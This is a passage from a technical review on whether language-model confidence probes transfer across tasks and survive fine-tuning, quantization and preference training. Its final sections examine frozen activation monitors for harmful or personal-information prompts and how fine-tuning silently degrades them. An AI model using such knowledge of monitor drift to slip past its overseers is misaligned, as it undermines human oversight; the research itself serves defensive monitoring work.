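The best evidence for a shared signal comes from probes that read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the average activation for questions that a model went on to answer correctly, subtracted the average for the rest, and used the difference as the probe's direction. They fitted the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same TriviaQA outcomes, using only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model as input. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

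| Test questions | Direction from activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (multi-step word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier is a useful check for shortcuts. It does slightly better than the activations on TriviaQA, so the wording of a trivia question reveals a good deal about whether the model will answer correctly. But what the classifier learns there mostly doesn't transfer. The activations must contain something more general, at least for questions with short answers.

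A direction learned from trivia predicts which simple sums a model will get wrong about as well as it predicts errors about cities, but it fails on GSM8K, where problems need several steps. The table therefore doesn't quite support the paper's description of this failure as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness. Performance on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used, so a shortage of training data isn't the cause. The choice of layer explains a little of the failure. With the best layer for GSM8K, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68 across models.

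The direction may well track how familiar the subject of a question is. For Mistral 7B, the correctly answered birth-year questions with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored low. Familiarity is a good guide to whether a model will recall a fact, but a poor one to whether it will make a mistake partway through a calculation it hasn't started.

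Variety in the training data affected how well directions transferred, as the one-signal explanation predicts. Directions learned from the narrower datasets transferred only in some cases and were mostly perpendicular to each other, although the cities and notable people directions were similar to each other and to the TriviaQA direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some of the narrow directions had captured cues specific to their datasets. Directions transferred well between more pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, than in any other model, but one large model is not enough to show that size affects transfer.

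Teplica and colleagues tested where in the network the signal arises. They blanked out part of a question, such as a person's name, then restored the original activations at one location at a time. Restorations that brought back the correct answer generally brought back the probe's confidence too. Across eight models and five datasets, mostly of factual recall, they concluded that confidence arises in the same parts of the network as the answer. This fits a shared signal for recall. It also gives some reason to expect other signals for other tasks, since a model that uses different parts of the network for a different task might also produce its confidence in those parts.

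### The same questions in another language

Translating a question doesn't change the knowledge needed to answer it, so comparing languages avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between datasets. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on French answers, with no labels in the other languages, and tested it on translations of the same question sets. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, using activations from the answer's last token. MKQA contains general-knowledge questions, and Global-MMLU contains exam questions that the researchers posed without answer options.

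| Test language | MKQA: AUROC, probe trained on French | MKQA: AUROC, probe trained on the test language | Global-MMLU: ECE, probe trained on French | Global-MMLU: model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 27% |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 26% |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 22% |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 22% |

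The French probe loses almost no performance on Spanish but a great deal on Japanese. Across all language pairs, transfer was broadly better between closely related languages, though Russian is an obvious exception in this table. The Japanese result also depends on the questions. On Global-MMLU, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.72 in Japanese, only 0.07 below a probe trained on Japanese. Removing the middle layers from the probe's input hurt performance, which agrees with earlier evidence that models represent different languages most similarly in those layers.

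Calibration followed a different pattern. According to Kyriakou and colleagues, it depended mainly on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages, as we would expect if the signal stayed the same while the share of right answers changed. But the scores themselves must also have shifted, because the model's accuracy on Global-MMLU is only five points lower in Russian than in French, far too small a difference to produce an ECE of 0.42.

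These results support the idea that models carry one signal of correctness across languages in factual question answering, but they don't show whether the same signal extends to other kinds of task.

### Mathematics, and the length of the question

Some transfer also occurs within mathematics. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a model's activations whether it would reach a correct answer. The network predicted about as well when they kept fewer than 1% of its input coordinates, which they call value neurons. The value neurons found on GSM8K, MATH500 (harder mathematics problems) and ARC (science questions) overlapped more than expected by chance.

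A value probe that reads only the question, trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH500, had an AUROC of 0.692 on GSM8K. That was the best of the methods compared, but question length alone scored 0.661. Longer problems tend to be harder, and a probe could easily learn length on one set of problems and apply it to another. The transfer is real and may be useful, but a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence for an internal signal of correctness. For the smallest model tested, question length scored higher than the value probe even on MATH500 itself (0.77 versus 0.71). Answer length may be a similar confound, since *U-Space* (2026) cites research linking it to both uncertainty scores and correctness.

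Xu and colleagues also set value neurons to zero and let the model answer again. Zeroing the top 1% of these neurons in one layer of a Qwen model cut accuracy from 75% to 37% on MATH500 and from 93% to 53% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose by 4 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3 on another. This looks like a division between reasoning and recall, which would fit the several-signals explanation, though Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The experiment measured the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether a probe could still read the model's confidence about facts after the intervention.

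### The case for several signals

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) make the most direct argument that models carry several signals. They fitted a separate linear probe for each of 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, mathematics, code and questions with lists as answers. Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on their own dataset but close to chance on the others, and nearly all the probe directions were close to perpendicular. Some probes did transfer within a subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on three sets of mathematical word problems predicted correctness on one another's datasets, sometimes as well as a probe trained on the dataset being tested. Probes also transferred between some of the factual datasets.

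The perpendicular directions are weak evidence, for the reasons already given. But unstable weights can't be the only reason the directions are perpendicular, because the narrow directions in *No Answer Needed* came from differences between averages and were mostly perpendicular too. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also uses averages and reports nearly perpendicular subspaces for different types of task.

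Another problem with the near-chance transfer result is that Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the probe's cut-off as well as its ranking. In *No Answer Needed*, the trivia direction ranked Ministral 8B's answers to questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 0.50 with a cut-off chosen on trivia. A probe with an accuracy near 0.5 may therefore still rank answers well and need only a new cut-off.

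The number of signals may also depend on the model's training. In the same study, probes transferred better between datasets after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The study's proposed explanation is that this training merges separate kinds of uncertainty into one. If so, results from base models overstate how poorly probes transfer in most deployed systems.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar boundary between subjects in five instruction-tuned models. Kale trained a probe on activations recorded after the answer, then trained a predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from activations recorded before the answer. Within factual recall, logic or mathematics, a predictor trained on two datasets transferred to a third with lower calibration error than a probe trained directly on correctness. Transfer between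 subjects was substantially worse. Large differences in accuracy are an unlikely cause, because Kale limited each dataset to at most 65% right or wrong answers. But the form of the answers also changed with the subject, from short facts to multiple choice to worked solutions, so a shortcut based on answer form remains possible.

Mathematics also had a weaker signal to transfer. Even on familiar data, the mathematics probes had an average AUROC of 0.63 before the answer and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.70 and 0.76 for the factual probes.

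Error detection can transfer between tasks in one direction and fail in the other, which is hard to explain if a model has either one signal of correctness or completely separate ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested error-detection probes across TriviaQA and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The MNLI probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe had only 0.59 on MNLI, where a probe trained on MNLI had 0.87. A model with a shared signal and additional task-specific ones would produce this asymmetry if the MNLI probe relied mainly on the shared signal and the TriviaQA probe mainly on a signal specific to trivia.

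### A detector that recognised the task

The clearest case of a shortcut comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked statements that the source text didn't support. Its tasks are question answering, summarisation, and data-to-text, which means turning structured data into prose. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that data-to-text responses contained far more hallucinations than the others. In the test set for Llama-2-7B, the rate was 82%, against about 35% for question answering and 34% for summaries. The data-to-text prompts also contain structured data in JSON format, and a linear probe could identify these prompts from the activations without error.

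A detector can therefore score well by recognising JSON. The researchers built a rule that flags all data-to-text responses and only those. With the three tasks equally represented, it flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the sound ones, which gives an AUROC of (0.54 + 0.88)/2 = 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, combines attention to the source text with a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge alters its output, and it scored 0.73.

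The control was to test each task separately, so that the type of task could no longer separate right responses from wrong ones. ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and a worse-than-chance 0.40 on data-to-text. Its overall AUROC had come largely from comparing responses to different tasks.

Linear probes did somewhat better within each task, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 using the best layer for each. Probes trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56, and probes trained on all of RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD were also near chance. These transfer tests were harsher than necessary because they used the layers that had worked best on the three tasks combined, where a probe can score higher by recognising the task. With those layers, the probes reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task they were trained for, so their scores could not fall far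 before reaching chance.

Shortcuts can also arise within a single task. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier finding that SAPLMA, a probe meant to detect false statements, dropped to chance accuracy when the test sentences were negated. The probe had apparently learned something closer to "true and contains no negation".

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

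A partly shared signal fits the results on short factual questions, including those across languages. Shortcut learning fits the RAGTruth results, and probably part of the failure to transfer between other datasets that differ in format. The failure to transfer from recall to multi-step reasoning is the hardest to interpret. Reasoning may have its own signal, or the activations may contain little information about correctness until the model has worked through the problem. Xu and colleagues found AUROCs mostly above 0.8 on a set of mathematics problems when they read the activations at the end of the response, so a fair test should use activations from that point.

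Such a test would need to control the shortcuts and look for the signal at the same time:

1. Collect a model's answers to recall questions and to multi-step problems, in the same format and matched for length. Include equal numbers of right and wrong answers of each kind.
2. Confirm that a classifier given only the format and the lengths of question and answer scores close to 0.5.
3. Train one probe on the recall questions and another on the problems, then compare their AUROCs on new problems. Repeat this while making the recall questions more varied.
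4. Remove the recall probe's direction from the activations recorded on the problems, and fit the second probe again.

If the recall probe performs nearly as well as the probe fitted on the problems, the model has one signal and the earlier failures came from shortcuts. If the recall probe stays at chance even with varied training data, while the other probe does well, the signals are separate. If both fail, there is no linear signal. The removal in the fourth step tests for partial overlap. A drop in the refitted probe's AUROC would show that the two kinds of question share part of a direction. No drop would be harder to interpret, because a model can store the same information along more than one direction.

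## Does fine-tuning spoil a model's own confidence scores and thresholds?

Operators who don't want to fit a probe can score answers with the model's own token probabilities or with the agreement between several samples. Whether these scores rank answers better or worse after an update depends heavily on the task. Thresholds are more fragile, since one chosen on the old model can stop working even when the update improves both ranking and calibration.

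### Ranking can move either way

The broadest test of ranking is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART-Base to Qwen-2.5-14B, on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and GSM8K, and computed 12 confidence scores before and after. Some scores use token probabilities, and others compare answers sampled with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The paper calls its outcome "calibration" but measures PRR, so its results concern only ranking.

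After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, 43 of them significantly, and rose in 104, 47 of them significantly. This near-even split is probably misleading, because some scores seem to have entered the calculation with the wrong sign. Token entropy carries nearly the same information as token probability, but high entropy means doubt, so it has to be reversed before the two are compared. Their PRRs should then rise or fall together. Instead they moved in opposite directions in all 18 pairs of model and task, by almost equal amounts (+0.63 and −0.64 for BART on SQuAD, for example), most likely because entropy was not reversed. Six other scores, on which a high value also seems to mean doubt, mostly show the same pattern. Reversing all seven would change the totals to roughly 150 improvements and 66 declines.

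Average token probability, which has no such problem, gives a clearer picture. The table shows how much its PRR changed.

| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | +0.21 | +0.63 | −0.47 |
| Flan-T5-Base | +0.34 | +0.13 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.12 | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.22 |

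Ranking improved in 13 pairs and got worse in five, four of them on GSM8K. The two largest declines, for BART and Flan-T5 on GSM8K, may not mean much. In both cases all 12 scores moved up or down by almost exactly the same amount, perhaps because such small models solve too few problems to rank reliably.

The starting point is another weakness, because a model that hasn't yet learned the task may continue the text instead of attempting an answer, and its confidence then doesn't refer to an answer. Between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and the last, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the declines were significant. Much of the large change in PRR therefore happens while the model is first learning to do the task.

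Further training can still change how well a confidence score works, so a test on one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next. PRR dropped by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and the score that worked best for Qwen on translation early in training was not the best later. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations, or in 13 when the number of training steps was the same.

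The study also tracked individual answers from the first epoch to the end of training. Token probabilities tended to rise whether or not the answers improved. For Llama on SQuAD, confidence rose without an improvement in quality for 51% of answers, and fell without a decline in quality for 12%. One reason may be that answers resembling the training data become more probable, whether or not they are correct. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence had a small positive correlation with similarity to the training set.

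An agreement score, the variance in word overlap between dropout samples, appeared to move towards underconfidence instead. This result is less certain because the variance is one of the seven scores that seem to have the wrong sign. If the sign was also wrong in this analysis, it treated more agreement between samples as lower confidence, and both kinds of score actually moved towards overconfidence.

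On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, AUROC fell after fine-tuning in 35 of 72 cases. The scores often ranked answers poorly even before fine-tuning. The AUROC of token probability went from 0.69 to 0.55 for Qwen and from 0.40 to 0.52 for Gemma-2-9B, so both ended close to chance (0.5).

### How a threshold fails while accuracy holds

An invented example shows why thresholds are more fragile than rankings. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four choices each, and always gives the choices probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The right answer is its first choice on 60 questions, its second on 32, its third on five and its fourth on three. An operator wants sets of choices that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The conformal method lists the probabilities the model gave to the right answers, from highest to lowest, and uses the 91st, which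 is 0.25, as the threshold. Each set keeps the choices with at least that probability, which are the top two, so coverage is 92%.

If fine-tuning then doubles all the logits, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The order of the choices is the same, so accuracy is still 60%. But the second choice no longer passes the cut-off, so each set shrinks to one choice and coverage falls to 60%. Confidence in the top choice, which matched accuracy exactly at 0.60, is now 23 points too high.

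Flattening the probabilities has the opposite effect. If they became 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.22, three choices would pass and coverage would rise to 97%, but the larger sets would be less informative.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's confidence scores and still make an existing cut-off less useful. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, built a system that answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only when its confidence is below a cut-off. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B improved this score on TriviaQA, raising AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and reducing ECE from 0.26 to 0.05. But at a cut-off of 0.10, the share of questions that triggered a lookup fell from 25.0% to 1.6%, and the accuracy gained from lookups fell from 9.1 points to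 0.8.

Before fine-tuning, the model's scores were mostly near 0 and 1, so the choice of cut-off made little difference. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.90 increased lookups only from 21.5% to 30.6% of questions. Fine-tuning spread the scores out, which made the choice of cut-off important. At a cut-off of 0.20, the fine-tuned model looked up 19.4% of questions and gained 8.3 points.

### Coverage over a series of updates

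*Continual Calibration* measured the same kind of failure over repeated updates. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune five Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral models on one task after another. For each task, they kept the original conformal threshold, set for 90% coverage, and checked its coverage after later updates. Across seven series of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by about 21 points on average, and accuracy by five to six. The gap between the two declines was widest for Llama-3 8B on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

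Protecting accuracy during fine-tuning did not prevent most of the loss in coverage. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed series, Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. Mixing a stored 5% of earlier training examples back into training reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. With nine other methods for preventing forgetting, coverage also fell by more than 22 points.

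The proposed cause is score drift, a change in the distribution of the scores that right answers receive. Let $F(t)$ be the share of right answers whose nonconformity score is at most $t$, so that coverage at a threshold $\hat q$ is $F(\hat q)$. The researchers measured score drift as the largest gap between the old and new $F$ curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). For Pythia-1.4B on GLUE, score drift explained 89% of the variance in coverage drift, and accuracy drift explained 18%.

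The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because the two quantities are mathematically linked:

$$|F_{\text{old}}(\hat q) - F_{\text{new}}(\hat q)| \;\le\; \sup_t |F_{\text{old}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)|$$

The right side is the largest of a set of gaps, and the left side, the coverage drift, is one of them, so a strong correlation is to be expected. The 18% is more useful to an operator because it means that steady accuracy is poor evidence that a threshold still works. Measuring score drift also requires labels, because it uses the scores of the correct answers.

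The study's most dramatic result doesn't show that confidence fails before accuracy, because accuracy had almost no room to fall. In one run of Pythia-1.4B, coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, while accuracy changed by only two points. But MNLI has three labels, and the model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 0.30, about chance. If a model can't tell the labels apart, its prediction sets need to hold nearly all three to reach a coverage of 0.87. If fine-tuning then moves probability onto one label, and only that label passes the old threshold, coverage drops to about a third, very close to the measured 0.34. Coverage fell similarly on QNLI and RTE, which have two labels each, and accuracy on those tasks also started at or below chance, at 0.39 and 0.49.

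The same run also failed in the other direction. After the last update, coverage was 1.00 on both MNLI and MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a two-label task like MRPC, an imperfect model can reach full coverage only if some sets contain both labels, which give the user no information. Averaging coverage across tasks hides such failures because sets that are too large on some tasks offset sets that are too small on others. Coverage at the end of this run averaged 0.93 across the six tasks, despite being only 0.80 on one of them. These figures are inconsistent with the study's summary, which reports an average loss of 15 points for the same model and series over three runs, with standard deviations typically between one and three points.

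The evidence that coverage collapses before accuracy therefore comes mainly from the larger models, and only if they started well above chance. The narrower claim, that an old threshold can't be trusted after fine-tuning, doesn't depend on that condition. An operator can restore the guarantee by refitting the threshold after each update, but must keep labelled examples for every task.

### Why preference training could inflate confidence

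The best-known finding on how training affects confidence dates from OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback made calibration worse even when accuracy improved.

Differences between the training objectives could explain this. Suppose that on a group of similar questions, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model gives A probability $p$ and B probability $1-p$. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise cross-entropy, $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning that rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0 maximises $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

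Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It minimises

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ a positive constant. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so there is no point at which a gap between the two answers is wide enough. In practice training stops long before the extreme, so the argument predicts a direction but not a size.

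Experiments that measure confidence by agreement between samples fit the prediction. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was badly calibrated, while the version with supervised fine-tuning alone stayed closer to the base model's calibration.

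*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks token probabilities through each stage of Tülu 3, a public training recipe for Llama-3.1-8B. It uses 22,267 factual questions and counts the answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Right, at 0.95 or more | Wrong, at 0.95 or more | Share of these answers that are wrong |
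|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% of questions | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

With a fixed cut-off of 0.95, an operator would accept about four times as many answers from the final model as from the base model, and the error rate among them would triple. That is a serious loss, but milder than the paper's headline figure suggests. That figure is a 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors across five pairs of models, and it does not account for the increase in confident right answers. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the base models or the tuned ones were more accurate, so its comparisons of ECE are unreliable.

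The prompt had a large effect. For Llama-3-8B, Huang and colleagues counted 18 confident errors from the base model and 637 from the tuned model with its usual chat template, but only 108 from the tuned model with a bare question. They attribute most of the overconfidence to the new weights, but in their counts the template accounts for about 85% of the increase for Llama, roughly half for Mistral and roughly two thirds for Qwen. An operator could therefore invalidate a threshold just by changing the template.

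Sampling did little to expose these errors. Across ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. Together with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, these findings make it less likely that agreement scores generally drift towards underconfidence.

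Reinforcement learning can also compress scores into a narrow range. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers and rewards each relative to the group's average. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A cut-off of 0.95 that separated answers before training would then accept nearly all of them. Because ECE can fall when accuracy improves, Ma and colleagues used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

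### Evidence that training can help

Other experiments didn't find the same harm. Besides the fine-tuned model in their lookup system, Xie and colleagues trained two more versions of Qwen3-4B on the same data, one with GRPO and one with DPO. They averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
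| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO's ranking got worse, although the paper's abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the gain in accuracy, which brings accuracy closer to confidence even if confidence doesn't change. This fits the GRPO results well, as accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8 points.

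The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment measures the effect of a further round, not the first. The success of supervised fine-tuning may also not extend to fine-tuning for other purposes. The training data covered the same seven tasks and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model practised the judgment it was tested on.

In their study of 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both ranking and calibration, whether they measured confidence by token probabilities, stated numbers or hedging. However, they compared base and post-trained versions only within the Qwen3 family. Their prompt also asked every model for a short chain of reasoning and a confidence score. Base models aren't trained to follow such instructions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose their good calibration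 on mathematics when they reason before answering. The prompt may therefore have put base models at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have had with short, direct answers. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, and the effect of preference training on confidence depends on how the operator asks the question.

### Quantization moves scores less

Quantization usually has a smaller effect. Tao and colleagues tested two common formats, FP8 and AWQ, on Qwen3 models. Ranking and calibration mostly got slightly worse, typically by less than 5%, with larger declines in smaller models. Quantization also tends to shift confidence in a different direction from preference training. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit models were slightly less confident than the originals in most cases, with larger drops for some model and dataset combinations.

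A small average change can still affect many decisions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization lowered confidence in the true labels and increased calibration error. The effect was strongest on examples where the original model was already uncertain. If the operator's cut-off lies in that uncertain range, the largest shifts in score will be near the cut-off, where even a small shift can change the decision.

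Success with a refitted threshold also doesn't show that the old one would have worked. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the error rate stayed below its 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but the researchers had set a new threshold at each precision. The share of questions the models answered changed more than the error rate. The scores had evidently shifted, so a threshold carried over from the 16-bit model might have let the error rate exceed 10% or rejected more answers than necessary.

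## Does a frozen probe survive an update of its model?

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned from the old model's activations. If an update changes those activations, the probe may rank answers less accurately, and its old threshold may no longer fit. In the broadest test, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that quantization left most frozen probes intact, while fine-tuning damaged about half of them. Those probes detect risky prompts rather than wrong answers, so applying the results to correctness probes is an inference.

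### Quantization spares most probes, fine-tuning doesn't

Duan used two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained linear probes for four properties of a prompt:

- whether it is harmful;
- whether it contains personal information;
- whether it is unsafe or only sounds unsafe, using the test set XSTest ("How can I kill a person?" against "How can I kill a Python process?");
- whether the situation it describes has high stakes, using synthetic prompts.

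Each probe read the activation at the prompt's final token, at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsamples, froze them, and tested them on the same held-out prompts after each of 12 updates. Five updates were quantization formats. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text. Another three merged those same adapters into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which adds LoRA to a model already quantized to 4 bits. Three of the quantization formats weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and probe version.

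All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
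| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made practically no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the operator serves the model. QLoRA has the worst result, but part of the difference may come from the training data, because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

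The 1,680 fine-tuned cells are also not fully independent, because they come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model (the merged versions are copies). The published confidence intervals treat every cell as independent, so they are probably too narrow. In a check on this, adapters trained with three different random seeds gave median losses within 0.024 of each other.

How well a frozen probe survived depended about as much on the property it detects as on the type of update. In the next table, recall is the share of positive prompts a probe catches while wrongly flagging 1% of negative prompts.

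| Property | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe or only sounds unsafe | 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% | 0% |

These percentages understate the risk from fine-tuning, because a third of the cells are quantized models, where almost nothing dropped. Among fine-tuned models, at least 82% of the personal-information cells had a big drop and 43% became unusable. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal information differently, which may have disturbed the activations the personal-information probe reads. That probe also started closest to the 0.70 line. But safety training had little effect on the XSTest probe, so training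 a behavior doesn't always spoil a probe for a related property.

A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in recall at the threshold an operator uses. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 0.12 in recall under a strict false-alarm limit. The losses differ because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict limit sets a threshold that only the highest scores pass.

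### The signal moves but mostly survives

A fall in AUROC could mean that fine-tuning erased the property from the activations, or that the model now represents it in a different direction. To find out which, Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the activations. This is readout drift, where the model still represents the property but in a direction that the old probe's weights no longer match.

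As an invented example, suppose the average activations of two classes lie 2.5 units apart, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe pointing along the difference between the averages has an AUROC of 0.96. If an update rotates that difference by 60 degrees, the averages are only half as far apart along the old probe's direction, since cos 60° = 0.5, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.81. Retraining the probe restores the AUROC to 0.96.

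If the update instead adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, every score changes by $w^\top d$, so the ranking stays the same but the probabilities change. With $w^\top d = 1.5$, an answer that the probe used to give a probability of 0.50 now gets 0.82. A shift therefore damages calibration but, unlike a rotation, leaves discrimination intact.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into interpretable features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues similarly propose that the features found in a base model stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns.

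Real rotations can be large without harming a probe much. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested each one unchanged on two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A 35-degree rotation still leaves 82% of the separation between the classes, which is often enough when they are far apart.

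Much of the change in probe directions seems to happen when a base model first becomes an assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across versions of the open model Olmo. It reports a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) between the base model and those versions. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely changed, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher. The type of update is therefore a rough guide to its risk, and a probe trained on an assistant model may survive updates better than one trained on its base model.

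### Why some studies find almost no loss

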